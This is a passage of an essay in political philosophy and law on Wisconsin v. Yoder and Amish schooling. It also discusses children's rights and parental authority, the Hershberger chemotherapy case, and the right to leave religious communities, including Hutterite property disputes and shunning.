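Ebels-Duggan's longer article, *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, distinguishes two kinds of school that critics often confuse. One teaches the parents' outlook and hides the alternatives. The other teaches that outlook as true but also tells pupils what other people believe and that they are legally free to change their minds. She rejects the first because citizens have to learn to cooperate with people who disagree with them. She defends the second and denies that it threatens any kind of autonomy children have a right to, since a person can, for example, think hard about what equality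 requires without ever being tempted by racism.

Amish schooling doesn't fit neatly into either type. Children who ride in hired vans and sell produce to tourists know that other ways of living exist, but they don't learn much about them in class.

Some philosophers accept the consequence that Ebels-Duggan treats as a mistake. Hohl's *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (2025) describes Matthew Clayton's view that parents must stay neutral between religions and other comprehensive outlooks. They may send a child to a religious school, but not because they want her to adopt the religion. Millum shows that Feinberg's framework does not support this view. An adult's autonomy rights do not forbid her friends to persuade her, so a child's matching rights cannot forbid her parents to do so. Brainwashing is different because it damages a child's ability to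 think.

This bears on the fourth premise, about how much the parents' interests weigh. The political theorist William Galston defends what he calls expressive liberty, the freedom to live by one's deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning, which for him includes raising one's children in those beliefs. Murdoch answers that the children will have deepest beliefs too, and that Galston seems to reserve the liberty for their parents. Shelley Burtt argues that parents may teach a single truth as long as they meet their children's developmental needs. Murdoch replies that learning to question and evaluate is one of those needs.

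Galston and Burtt make a good case for letting parents teach their religion, but neither gives much reason for letting them withhold arithmetic. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on what the child misses. Parents who end a child's schooling two years early need a weaker justification than parents who allow no schooling. White held this view, and perhaps Feinberg did too.

### Skills that open many lives

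Critics of the exemption can accept most of this and still make a good case by looking at what different lives require instead of counting them. A nurse, a lawyer and a carpenter all need to read, and so does an Amish shopkeeper who signs contracts, so someone can ask that every child learn to read without ranking law above farming. The same goes for arithmetic, fluent English and knowing how to check whether a claim is true. Learning these skills keeps a great many futures open to a child without closing any.

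Ebels-Duggan anticipates this move and says skills raise the same problem, because someone must still decide which lives children should be able to lead. She is right in principle, but the problem is much smaller for skills used in nearly every life on both lists, and people who disagree about God can agree on a fair number of such skills.

The two upbringings also differ in a way that the table doesn't show. High school threatens Amish life mainly by changing what teenagers want, but an adult who missed it may be unprepared for the life she chooses. Suppose an Amish girl goes to high school, learns algebra and biology, and decides that she doesn't want to be Amish. She could still farm and ask for baptism. Her wishes have changed, and if Millum is right about persuasion, changing them in this way violates no right. Now suppose that she leaves school at 14 and decides at 22 that she wants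 to be a nurse, but lacks the preparation.

Amish parents can answer that a girl who has spent her teens among worldly classmates can no longer take Amish life seriously, so it is effectively closed to her. But if closing an option in a child's mind counts, it also counts against an Amish upbringing, which is meant to make other lives unthinkable. The parents do better to deny that it counts, which limits the dispute to the skills an Amish child isn't taught.

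The argument that children need school to learn skills is strongest for the earliest years and gets weaker as subjects become more specialized. It is not decisive against the Amish, because their eight years of school normally cover reading and arithmetic. But William Fischel told Dartmouth (2012) that almost three-quarters of the Amish school day goes to those subjects and spelling, with very little science, history, social studies, art or music. Few farmers need chemistry, but many outside jobs require either some science or a diploma that certifies it, and a person who could teach herself the science may still need the diploma.

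In *Yoder Revisited*, Raley (2011) accuses many Amish and similar communities of using the ruling to hold back the economic and religious mobility of people raised in them, and argues that the Court should overturn it. The argument from skills does not require overturning the ruling. A state could keep the exemption but ask for some science before the end of eighth grade or, as Pennsylvania did, a few hours of academic work a week afterward. It could also make it cheap and easy for adults to finish school, which would reduce what a fourteen-year-old loses by leaving school.

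*Yoder* may discourage the first of these changes. Fischel says the Amish are reluctant to alter their schools because they fear losing the ruling's protection and ending up "at the mercy of state school officials". They believe officials will leave them alone as long as their schools perform about as they did forty years earlier, and he thinks they are right. He calls the result an "educational ceiling". Parents who might like their children to learn more science therefore have a legal reason not to ask for it.

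## Who may decide for the child

People can agree that a child should learn enough to lead more than one kind of life and still disagree about who decides what is enough. In *Yoder*, the parents, the state and the Amish church each had a view. Burger weighed the parents' claim against the state's and counted the survival of the church in the parents' favor. Justice Douglas objected that this left out the child, who would have to live with the result.

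### The children who did not testify

Douglas voted for Jonas Yoder because Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified that high school was against her religion. He would not extend the exemption to the other two fathers until a Wisconsin court had heard from their children, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy. If an Amish child wants to go to high school and is mature enough for that wish to be respected, he wrote, the state may well be able to override the parents. He added that a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", and would have to break with Amish tradition to do it.

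Burger, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority, replied that the children were not parties to the case. Wisconsin had prosecuted the fathers and had never argued that they were keeping their children at home against the children's wishes. He added that a state siding with a child against her parents' religious objections would raise "grave questions of religious freedom".

Burger was right about the procedure, but the fathers' own motion to dismiss the charges relied on their children's religious liberty as well as theirs. If a father can use his daughter's faith as a defense, a court may fairly ask whether she holds it. The same year, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court cited Douglas's dissent when it sent a case back so that the trial judge could hear the view of a child whose mother had refused to allow a medical procedure.

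### What a teenager's answers in court can show

Frieda Yoder was 15 when she testified in open court, in front of the lawyers, the spectators and her family's minister, who had already explained why his religion forbade high school. The law professor Emily Buss reprints the exchange in *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* (1999). Most of the questions were leading ("Do you want to live according to the way of your people?"), and 13 of Frieda's 16 replies were "Yes". When the state's lawyer asked whether she had passed every grade, she gave the only surprising answer, that she had failed one, and the lawyer moved on.

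Frieda may have meant what she said, but Buss argues that nobody can tell, because a girl who secretly longed for high school had every reason to give the same answers. Better questions would not help much. A child who disagrees with her parents can lie, and learn that adults will accept an insincere answer, or she can tell the truth and damage her place in her family and church. If the judge then ignores her, she has taken that risk for nothing. If the judge acts on her wishes, officials have to get her to school every morning while she lives with parents who oppose it, and Buss wonders whether they would call out the National Guard.

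Buss tentatively accepts that children have religious rights of their own, and cites a study in which 23 percent of ninth to eleventh graders gave a different religious preference from their parents'. She also points out that the state is already involved in family disagreements, since its laws stop children from supporting themselves and let parents control where they go. But she would have courts wait until a child comes forward. The child could then have a free lawyer and join her parents' case or bring her own.

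Buss's model is the procedure the Supreme Court set out for abortion in *Bellotti v. Baird* (1979). It let a minor go to a judge without telling her parents, and either show that she was mature enough to decide or persuade the judge that an abortion was in her interest. Buss thinks this was too great an obstacle for pregnant teenagers, who cannot wait, but that a similar obstacle is about right for religion, because a young person can develop religious convictions in private and act on them as an adult. She accepts that some children with genuine claims would never use the procedure.

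That reasoning suits belief better than schooling. At 18 an Amish girl can worship as she likes, but she can't go back to ninth grade, and Douglas was worried about the lost schooling. The procedure would also help very few Amish children, since a fourteen-year-old would have to find a lawyer in a world she barely knows. Judges in custody disputes often talk to children privately, and a private interview would at least have kept the minister out of the room. But if the judge had then ordered Frieda to attend school, her parents would have guessed what she had said.

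Bandman sides with Douglas but gives the child's own wishes much less weight. He distinguishes rights that protect a person's choices from rights that protect her interests, and argues that children have "rights to develop" of the second kind, including a right to enlightenment. Martin, the boy with the cleft palate, agreed with his father's refusal of surgery, but Bandman thinks he had a right to the operation anyway. By the same reasoning, Barbara Miller should have gone to high school whether or not she wanted to, whereas Douglas would have let her stay at home if she had told a judge that she shared her parents' faith.

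Bandman imagines a wise friend who talks the parents out of their plan and whom they later thank. This picture of outside help is attractive, but a truant officer is not such a friend, and Bandman offers no way to ensure that state officials will be wise.

### Parents as trustees

Richard Arneson, a philosopher, and Ian Shapiro, a political scientist, criticized *Yoder* in *Democratic Autonomy and Religious Freedom* (1996). They regard parents as trustees whose authority exists for the child's benefit and stops where it would damage the child's interests. *Special Agents*, an essay on parental authority, compares parents to doctors and lawyers. A lawyer can run a case largely without outside interference, but only while she serves the client. Parents who stop serving the child would likewise lose their claim to be left alone.

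Arneson and Shapiro count taking part in democracy among the child's interests. The Amish mostly keep out of politics, but an Amish girl will be able to vote at 18 whatever her church thinks of it, and her vote will affect other people, as Amish votes did in the Iowa school merger. If she leaves the church, she will be an ordinary citizen who has studied very little history or government. The argument is a stronger case for teaching those subjects than for requiring two more years of school, because an Amish school could teach them before the end of eighth grade.

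Treating parents as trustees also raises the problem of conflicts of interest. Courts are wary of a trustee who stands to gain from a decision, and the Amish fathers believed that their own salvation was at stake as well as their children's. They could reply that their interests and their children's therefore coincided. The officials also had a conflict, since the school district stood to lose state aid.

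Bandman thinks even "trustee" gives parents too much discretion, and prefers to call them guardians, who protect what belongs to the child and have far less freedom than trustees to decide what to do with it.

### Dwyer's attack on parental rights and Gilles's defense

James Dwyer, a law professor, denies that parents have any right to control a child's upbringing. His book *Religious Schools v. Children's Rights* (1998) provoked a long and hostile review from another law professor, Stephen Gilles, in *Hey, Christians, Leave Your Kids Alone!* (1999). As Gilles sets it out, Dwyer's argument goes roughly like this:

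1. Nobody is entitled to use another person, without that person's consent, to advance his own interests.
2. Children are persons, and their interests count as much as anyone else's.
3. Parental rights let parents make choices that harm their children, including choices made for the parents' own religious reasons.
4. Parents should therefore have only a privilege of raising their children, within limits that the state sets for the children's benefit.

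When parents and officials disagreed, Dwyer would have a judge decide which choice was better for the child, without presuming that the parents were right or counting any benefit in the next life. He would also forbid religious schools to employ uncertified teachers, such as those the Amish schools in Iowa employed. He accepts that his proposals would make such schools "unrecognizable" and considers that a cause for celebration.

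Gilles replies that a small child can't run her own life, so if her parents don't control it, officials and judges will. Dwyer would let a court overrule the parents even when the child agreed with them. Gilles prefers what he calls the parentalist presumption, under which the parents' decision stands unless the state shows that it is plainly harmful. He argues that parents, even if they sometimes choose badly, usually know their child better than a judge does, care more about her, and have to live with the consequences. He reads *Yoder* as an example of the presumption, because Burger ruled for the fathers only after finding that an Amish education would not harm the children's health.

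Gilles's general argument is stronger. Dwyer doesn't deny that parents usually know and care more about their children, and a judge who meets a child for an afternoon knows too little to plan her upbringing well. Moschella's *The Pre-Political Origins of Parental Rights* defends parents against a newer proposal by the law professors Anne Dailey and Laura Rosenbury, who would let the state enforce its view of a child's best interests even when fit parents disagree.

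But Gilles trusts parents mainly because they know their children, and that reason doesn't fit the Amish school decision very well. Knowing a child matters when a parent has to judge whether she is ready for a harder school or would be miserable there. The Ordnung sets the same limit for a girl who reads everything she can find and a boy who hates lessons. The fathers in *Yoder* were applying that rule, and could do so without knowing anything about Frieda, Barbara or Vernon.

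### The church behind the parents

The local church therefore strongly influences what the law treats as the parents' decision. A baptized father who sends his daughter to high school risks excommunication. Some Amish parents may privately want more schooling for a child than their church allows. Courts that defer to parents will not hear from these parents, because they are unlikely to defy the church and so have no dispute with the state.

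The church can argue that children need a living community to grow up in, and that this one can't last if each household makes its own rules. That is a reason for outsiders to be careful, but a poor reason to let the church decide for a particular child, because no one has a stronger interest than the church in keeping her in the community.

*Social Reproduction and Religious Reproduction* gives the decision to the democratic public. On this view, society has an interest in passing on its way of life through schools, just as parents do in passing on their religion. Voters and legislators should settle the conflict, it holds, and should consider writing exemptions into statute, as Kansas did after Garber lost in court. Legislatures treated the Amish well partly because the public liked them. A sect with a worse reputation could expect less from a vote, which is one reason to let judges protect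 religion at all.

### Sarah Hershberger's chemotherapy

In April 2013, Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio admitted Sarah Hershberger, a ten-year-old Amish girl, with fatigue and a lump near her collarbone. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals' *In re S.H.* (2013), doctors found advanced lymphoblastic lymphoma, with tumors in her neck, chest and kidneys. Her parents, Andy and Anna, agreed to chemotherapy that would take two years and three months. Sarah finished the first five-week phase and one week of the next. The cancer improved, but the drugs made her very ill, and she begged her parents to stop the treatment. In June they stopped it and turned to natural remedies.

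Her doctor, Prasad Bodas, testified that with the full treatment she had an 85 percent chance of surviving for at least five years. Without it, he said, she would die within six months to a year. He also acknowledged that chemotherapy would probably leave her infertile, could damage her heart and other organs, and carried a small risk of killing her. The county welfare agency declined to bring a neglect case. The hospital then approached Maria Schimer, a lawyer and registered nurse, who applied to become Sarah's guardian for medical decisions only.

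The trial judge, John Lohn, interviewed Sarah in private, which is close to what Douglas had wanted for Barbara and Vernon. She told him that she wanted to try natural things and might go back to chemotherapy if they did not work. She said that chemotherapy made her very sick, could damage her organs and would leave her unable to have babies. Sarah's answer was much fuller than the one the lawyers got from Frieda Yoder, but it is hard to separate from the opinions of Sarah's parents, since a ten-year-old would have learned about infertility from adults. The court's investigator and the guardian it had appointed to represent Sarah's interests both recommended that she resume treatment.

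Lohn refused Schimer's application in July because he saw no evidence that the parents were unfit. The appeals judges reversed him in August. They held that Ohio law allows a court to appoint a guardian if that would promote the child's interests, even when her parents are perfectly suitable. Lohn refused again in September. "They live a simple life, but this does not mean they are simple-minded," he wrote (Lupkin 2013, *Amish Girl, 10, Won't Be Forced to Have Chemo, Judge Rules*). He thought the treatment would harm the family too much, and he objected that Schimer had never met Sarah.

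On October 1, the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed him a second time in a further *In re S.H.* ruling (2013). The judges accepted that the family's fears were not "entirely unfounded". But drawing on *Prince*, they held that courts can limit parents' rights, even those based on honest convictions, to protect a child. Schimer became guardian on October 9 for a term running until February 2016, according to Burgess (2013).

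By then the Hershbergers had gone into hiding, and had left the country for a time to seek alternative treatment. Their lawyer said they would not return to the farm until the guardian was gone (Associated Press, 2014). Schimer could not contact them and asked to give up the attempt. The Ohio Supreme Court refused to reconsider the case in *In re Guardianship of S.H.* (2014), with two justices dissenting.

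Another judge, Kevin Dunn, formally ended the guardianship in October 2015. Sarah, then 12, appeared healthy and active, with no outward symptoms of the lymphoma, according to Reuters' *Ohio judge ends push to force chemotherapy on Amish girl* (2015). Dunn warned that the cancer could return and that her parents would then have to get her treated quickly.

Sarah was alive long after Bodas had expected her to die. Her survival is weak evidence for the natural remedies, because six weeks of chemotherapy had already shrunk her tumors and may have done more than he expected. It also doesn't show that her parents chose well. In the summer of 2013, he put her chance of survival at 85 percent with treatment and zero without it, and the appeals judges cited no other medical estimate of her chances without it.

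### Agreement when a child may die

On those figures, the rival views of who should decide mostly support ordering treatment. Arneson and Shapiro's trustees could not let the child die of a treatable disease, since all her other interests depend on her being alive. Dwyer's judge would compare an 85 percent chance of survival with no chance. Gilles's presumption gives way to clear evidence of harm, and Burger made an exception in *Yoder* for threats to a child's health. Douglas wanted judges to respect a mature child's wishes, but few ten-year-olds are mature enough to refuse cancer treatment. Buss's reason for leaving religious disagreements until adulthood fails if the child may not live that long.

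The agreement depends on the figures being so lopsided. If chemotherapy would have raised Sarah's chance of survival only from 80 percent to 84 percent, with the same side effects, Dwyer's judge might still have ordered it as slightly better for her, while Gilles would have left the choice to her parents. In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, the pediatrician and bioethicist Douglas Diekema argues that the threshold for overriding parents should be harm rather than the child's best interests. He says that "best interests" gives too little guidance and isn't the standard doctors actually use. The Ohio judges applied a best-interests test, but given Bodas's figures, a harm test would have led to the same result.

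The dispute over high school is more like the case with the small difference in survival. The loss from leaving school is uncertain, a determined adult can make up part of it, and people disagree about how much it matters. Someone who would order Sarah's chemotherapy can therefore consistently let Frieda Yoder leave school. It would be harder to defend making a girl attend ninth grade for the sake of her future while letting her parents refuse treatment she needs to survive.

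Lohn and the county agency would not override the parents even with Sarah's life at stake. Lohn worried partly about how to carry out a long treatment against a family's will, and what happened gave that worry some support. The appeals judges ordered the outcome that most theories recommend, and their order led Sarah to leave the hospital where doctors knew her case. With the family's cooperation, a court might have arranged regular scans and a return to chemotherapy if the tumors grew. Sarah had suggested something similar to Lohn. This compromise would have been risky, because Bodas thought any delay would make the cancer harder to treat, but Sarah received no chemotherapy under the guardianship either.

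## Group self-government and the right to leave

The Ohio judges had to decide about one girl's cancer treatment, but her parents belonged to a community that has its own rules about schooling, marriage and obedience and does not regard personal freedom as the highest good. Political philosophers disagree about what a liberal state, one committed to individual liberty and equal citizenship, owes to such a community. Leaving it alone may abandon some members to leaders they never chose, but reforming it means telling people how to live, which liberals usually oppose.

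The common compromise is to let a community run its own affairs as long as anyone who dislikes its rules can leave. Most writers on the subject accept some version of this right of exit, but they disagree about what a person needs to be free to leave.

### Kukathas's archipelago

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas demands the least of self-governing groups. In *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, Kukathas (1992) denied that groups have rights of their own and treated cultural communities as associations of individuals. He later compared a free society to an archipelago, with each community an island in "a sea of mutual toleration". This resembles Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, in which people move among communities of their choice. In *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, Fagan (2006) explains that Kukathas makes leaving "the individual's only fundamental right". On this view,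 members have other rights only if those rights follow from the right to leave or the community grants them.

Kukathas doesn't want the state to promote autonomy, the ability to examine one's way of life and choose another, because many communities don't value it. He thinks even people who do value it arrive at much of what they cherish by whim or accident. He also fears concentrated power. A harsh bishop can do great harm in one district, but a government that decides how everyone must bring up children can do great harm everywhere.

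Kukathas admits that people may lose a great deal by leaving. But "the magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom", he writes, in a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*. That is true of some losses. A banker who would lose a million-dollar bonus by resigning is as free to resign as a colleague with no bonus, but he could still pay the rent. A woman who would have no money, no trade and nowhere to sleep is in a different position, even if nobody stops her from leaving. Baccarini and Perhat raise this objection in *Living According to Conscience*. They share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience, but they think people need the capabilities to leave as well as freedom from coercion.

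Kukathas said in 1992 that the freedom to leave is meaningful only where a wider society is open to those who go. The Amish live within such a society, so someone who leaves Holmes County can rent a room in Columbus.

Children are the harder problem for Kukathas. A six-year-old can't leave, and her upbringing largely determines whether she will be able to leave at 18. His principle would have protected Jonas Yoder, but it would apparently also protect parents who ended their daughter's schooling at the fourth grade, since nobody would stop her from leaving as an adult.

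### Conditions on self-government

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, distinguishes two kinds of power a group might claim. External protections guard it against decisions by outsiders, as when Indigenous land rights stop outsiders from buying up territory. Internal restrictions limit the group's own members, usually to keep them from questioning or abandoning its traditions. Kymlicka thinks liberals can accept many external protections but must reject internal restrictions, because he values a culture for the options it gives its members.

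The distinction between protecting a group from outsiders and restricting its own members is easier to apply to land than to schools. The exemption in *Yoder* protected the Amish from Wisconsin and also limited what Amish teenagers would learn. Legal scholar Janet Halley's *Culture Constrains* challenges Kymlicka's claim that groups trying only to survive need not threaten their members' autonomy. The Amish gain few converts and survive by raising children who stay, so the group's survival is hard to separate from limits on its children's autonomy.

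Officials shouldn't necessarily end a restriction by force just because it is unjust. Kymlicka (2019) argues that the effect of enforcing human rights depends on whether the larger society treats the group fairly. Where relations between groups are more or less just, he writes, indifference to human rights leaves the weak "vulnerable to the whims of the powerful" in their own communities. Jeff Spinner-Halev, a political theorist, argued in 2001 that sparing an oppressed group from imposed reform often matters more than correcting the injustice inside it. These arguments give the Amish limited protection today because, although governments persecuted their ancestors terribly, the American state now treats them quite considerately.

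William Galston, who defends expressive liberty, wants the state to protect diversity rather than promote autonomy. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he lets groups live by illiberal rules if their members have a real ability to leave. Members must know about alternatives, be able to assess them, be free from anything like brainwashing, and be able to take part in at least one other way of life. These conditions are demanding, because a school that met them all would teach much of what advocates of autonomy want.

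The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Stephen Macedo start from what a democracy needs from its citizens. In *Democratic Education* (1987), Gutmann argued that neither parents nor officials may use schooling to stifle rational thought about different ways of life. She later added that judging public arguments takes mostly the same skills as judging how to live. If she is right, a school can't produce capable citizens without affecting their religious upbringing.

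Macedo agrees that liberal institutions must shape people's characters. In *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right*, he calls *Yoder* the "high water mark" of judges' willingness to accommodate religion, though *Mahmoud* has since made that description outdated. He had nevertheless supported the decision in 1995, with reservations. He did not consider the Amish good liberal citizens in important respects, but noted that they keep to themselves and don't wholly tyrannize their children.

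In *The Boundaries of Citizenship* (1994), Spinner-Halev built a theory of partial citizenship on the point that the Amish keep to themselves. He argued that people who take little part in politics and ask little of the state can do without some of the education that full citizens need. This explains why a democracy can exempt the Amish, but it is less convincing as a reason for exempting their children, who have not chosen to be partial citizens. The Amish can also return to politics when it suits them, as they did in Iowa.

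In *The Draw and Drawbacks of Religious Enclaves in a Constitutional Democracy*, Failer considers Kiryas Joel, a New York village of Satmar Hasidic Jews. She thinks enclaves have a legitimate place in a democracy, but that the state's duty to tolerate them depends on the activity. Because public education does so much to maintain a constitutional democracy, the state may sometimes restrict an enclave in that area when it would have to leave the enclave alone in others.

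In *The Liberal Conscience* (2006), Lucas Swaine, another political theorist, proposes a limited sovereignty for theocratic communities that withdraw from the world, somewhat like that of Native American tribes. They would have more power than any American church, governing themselves by religious law, but the state would still enforce basic protections, including the freedom to leave. Swaine argues that theocrats have reasons of their own to accept these limits, because anyone who thinks people must come to the true faith sincerely should want conscience to be free to reject false doctrines and accept the true one.

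Anabaptists, who have insisted on voluntary baptism for five centuries, should find that argument easy to accept. But the Amish haven't asked for sovereignty, and having it would make dissenters more vulnerable and more dependent on being able to leave, because the community would have more power over them. An Amish bishop can exclude a member from the church, while a community with its own courts could also fine him or take away his house.

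### Knowing the alternatives

A real right of exit has at least four parts. The person must:

1. know what other ways of living are available;
2. have the skills to live outside the community;
3. keep enough property to make a start;
4. be able to leave without losing every relationship.

Galston's conditions cover knowledge and skills but not money or family.

Amish teenagers know that other people live differently, but they may have little idea how someone with their background could start living that way. Schools could tell them, but some religious parents object to that.

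In the 1980s, fundamentalist Christian parents in Hawkins County, Tennessee, objected to required schoolbooks that introduced children to a variety of viewpoints. The trial judge in *Mozert v. Hawkins County* let their children skip the reading program and stay in public school, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in 1987. Courts have generally either ignored this complaint or answered that "mere" exposure to other viewpoints can't be indoctrination, because it leaves a child free, and perhaps freer, to choose her own way of life.

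Stolzenberg (1993), in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, argues that this answer misses the parents' complaint, because they saw the freedom to choose a way of life as the injury. A class that presents several religions side by side, without saying which is true, treats them all as matters of personal belief. A child may remain a Christian but come to see Christianity as one option among several. Stolzenberg also accuses judges of confusing an adult's interest in keeping her beliefs with a parent's interest in passing beliefs on. Letting a pupil disagree with the textbook protects her own beliefs but does little for a parent who doesn't want her to see them as open to choice.

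Judge Danny Boggs of the Sixth Circuit ruled against the parents with "a profound sense of sadness". He quoted a poem in which a man draws a circle to shut someone out, and others draw a larger circle to take him in. Boggs thought letting the children skip the readers would have been the larger circle. Stolzenberg points out that the school board could have claimed the same poem, because a common reading program also takes everyone in.

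Perhaps the parents overestimated what schools can do. The legal scholar Tyll van Geel cited evidence that schooling has little effect on pupils' political beliefs. Stolzenberg thinks this answer is too easy. Schools clearly don't give every pupil an unwavering attachment to democratic values, but they could still push many pupils in that direction.

Liberals have a better reply, which is that exposure does change children but isn't unfair for that reason. No upbringing is neutral in its effects, and keeping a child away from other views shapes her at least as much as showing them to her. But a liberal state can promise not to set out to favor one religion over another. Macedo, who has written at length about *Mozert*, adds that liberals needn't apologize for encouraging tolerance, since a free society depends on it. Stolzenberg considers a similar defense, that "indoctrination in tolerance"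 is justified because democracy and self-fulfillment require it. She objects that its supporters, too, treat all religious claims as subjective, and so assume what the parents deny.

The liberal reply justifies telling children what other people believe and that the law lets them change their minds. It doesn't justify teaching them that religion is a matter of taste, which a careful teacher can avoid. Stolzenberg is still right that even telling children about other beliefs and their legal rights works against parents who want leaving to be unthinkable, but anyone who insists on a real right of exit has already decided that parents may not make it so.

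### Skills and the position of girls

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that theorists of the right to leave had paid too little attention to sex. She argued that women often have the most reason to leave a group and the least ability to do so. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up expecting to serve a husband and children. Fagan similarly concludes that leaving is not effectively an option for some women.

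Okin's argument fits the Amish only in part. Amish girls go to school for the same eight years as boys, and baptized women vote on the Ordnung. But leaving is often harder for women. A young man who has worked on a building crew can ask another contractor for a job the week after he leaves. His sister may have spent those years on housework, gardening and looking after younger children, for which outsiders pay badly, if at all. Some Amish women teach or run shops, and would find leaving easier. Marriage and children make leaving harder, and the church forbids a wife to start a divorce.

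Okin also thought that leaving was a poor remedy for unfair treatment, because a woman may love her religion and her relatives and want only better terms within the community. In the 1990s, the legal philosopher Leslie Green had made a related argument about minorities within minorities, such as religious dissenters or gay people in a traditional group. He argued that a group asking the majority to respect its rights has no good reason to ignore the rights of its own minorities. He also argued that the possibility of leaving doesn't excuse mistreatment, because leaving a religion or culture is painful and risky. Green's argument is decisive against violence and abuse but weaker against ordinary religious rules, because a church couldn't have rules if it had to satisfy every dissenter.

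Outsiders can also misjudge which members want help. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh criticizes Okin for seeming to demand that minorities reform themselves before they receive group rights. His example is Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. He says French feminists who saw only subordination missed these reasons.

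Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, rejects the choice between state intervention and exit rights. She argues that theorists framed the problem this way because they overlooked how the state itself helps make women and girls vulnerable inside their groups. The school exemption seems a good example, since an Amish woman lacks qualifications partly because of her church's rule and partly because of the court ruling that let her parents follow it.

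### Hutterites who left with nothing

The Amish own their farms, tools and savings privately, so a person who leaves keeps what belongs to him, though at 19 that may be only a few months' wages. The Hutterites, another Anabaptist people, hold everything in common, and no individual owns a share of a colony's land or businesses. Members usually live and work in the colony all their lives. According to Esau's *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, someone who leaves takes nothing but his skills, unless the colony chooses to make him a gift.

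*Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) concerned a colony in Manitoba that had expelled several members who joined the Radio Church of God. The former members asked for their share of the colony's assets, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsions and held that they had no claim to any of the property. The majority treated the colony's farming as part of its religion and enforced the terms on which its members had joined. In a later tax appeal, Judge Thurlow applied the ruling and reasoned that members had no right to the colony's profits, individually or together, and were entitled only to subsistence.

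Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon, dissenting in *Hofer*, thought religious freedom had to include the freedom to abandon a religion, and that a church could not make rules that took this freedom away. In his view, a man hardly had this freedom if leaving meant losing his home, his work and everything he had helped to build.

The majority reasonably worried that paying every leaver a full share could ruin a colony. Suppose 100 people own land and equipment worth $10 million, and ten of them leave. Equal shares for them would cost $1 million, and the colony might have to sell land to raise it. Those who stayed had also organized their lives around a promise that nobody would take the property out. But the colony could instead pay each leaver a smaller sum, such as $20,000. That would cost $200,000 in total and cover several months' rent and some training for each person. The right to leave requires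 enough money to start a life outside, which is much less than an equal share.

Canadian courts have since given expelled Hutterites some protection, but only over procedure. In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), another Manitoba colony asked the courts to enforce an expulsion. The Supreme Court of Canada's judgment explains that Hutterites regard a person who refuses his punishment as having removed himself from the church. The court ruled for the expelled members because the colony had not given them adequate notice. Esau reports that the colony then gave proper notice and expelled them again, and that a Manitoba court held that they had no right to any of the colony's assets, although they had lived there all their lives.

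Even this modest review has critics. An essay published by Jewish Law accepts that courts may examine the procedure where property is at stake, since ownership is a secular matter, but argues that they should not review who belongs to a church. American judges often refuse to hear such cases at all. Church Law & Tax describes a South Dakota dispute in which one faction of Hutterites expelled another and denied it any of the property. A federal court dismissed the expelled members' suit because it would not interfere in the church's decision. Judges who abstain avoid ruling on doctrine, but the faction in possession usually keeps all the property.

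The South Dakota case grew out of a split that also divided Hutterites in Manitoba. Several years later, leaders of the two Manitoba groups agreed to end the lawsuits by dividing assets in proportion to each group's numbers at the disputed colonies. Their agreement shows that a Hutterite colony can give up part of its property and remain Hutterite. It is not a precedent for paying individuals who leave, because both groups still held property in common afterward.

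### Shunning and the courts

Shunning deprives people who leave of their relationships with those who stay, which a court could not divide the way it could divide the property of a colony that refuses to pay them. American courts have disagreed about whether people can sue over shunning.

In 1947, an Ohio jury awarded $5,000 to Andrew Yoder, whose Amish church had shunned him after he left for one that allowed cars. He needed a car to take his sick daughter for treatment. In *Bear v. Reformed Mennonite Church* (1975), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived a suit by Robert Bear, a farmer whose church had excommunicated him for criticizing it. Bear said that members, including his wife and children, had cut him off, and that he could no longer hire workers or get loans. The judges thought that shunning might interfere with marriage, family life and business enough to justify a remedy, but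 they did not decide whether Bear should win.

A federal appeals court ruled for the church in *Paul v. Watchtower* (1987). Janice Paul grew up among Jehovah's Witnesses and left in 1975. The Witnesses later changed their rules to require members to shun people who had withdrawn voluntarily, which Paul could not have taken into account when she decided to leave. Her childhood friends stopped speaking to her. The court held that the Constitution protected the practice and that emotional harm of this kind was not normally a ground for damages.

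In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British philosopher Brian Barry divided the costs of leaving a group into three kinds. Intrinsic costs are part of leaving itself, as when a person who quits a church can no longer enjoy membership. Associative costs come from choices that Barry thought people were entitled to make, such as a friend's decision to stop visiting. He objected to external costs, such as losing a job or facing an organized boycott over a change of religion.

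By this standard, the court was right to rule against Paul, and Bear had a case about his business but a much weaker one about his family. The standard is hard to apply among the Amish, whose friends, customers and employers may be the same few dozen people. A shopkeeper who stops buying from an excommunicated cousin may end both a friendship and the cousin's livelihood. Still, a court could order a church not to organize a boycott without requiring its members to socialize with the person it expelled.

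### Amish power over members

The political theorist Raphael Cohen-Almagor thinks people should be able to leave a community "free of penalties", and counts the denial of appropriate education to women among the practices that may justify state interference. He has also criticized the power the Amish hold over their members. The Amish limit a child's schooling before she is old enough to object, and they threaten an adult who breaks her baptismal vow with the loss of nearly everyone she knows. Each practice makes the other worse. A woman may take the vow at 19 knowing little about other lives, and discover at 30 that she can't break it without losing her parents and sisters.

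The Amish can reply that the penalty for leaving consists mostly of other people's choices about whom to associate with. The church doesn't lock anyone in or take anyone's savings. If the state forbade a woman to shun her brother, it would take away her freedom of religion and association to protect his, and nobody has a right to leave without disappointing anyone. The Amish also shun only people who took a vow as adults, and some churches lift the ban for a former member who joins another Anabaptist congregation.

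The baptismal vow provides a good defense of shunning, but a vow binds people more fairly when they understood what they were giving up. Limited schooling therefore weakens the consent that is supposed to justify shunning. An Amish parent who takes adult baptism seriously has a religious reason to want an eighteen-year-old to know more about the alternatives.

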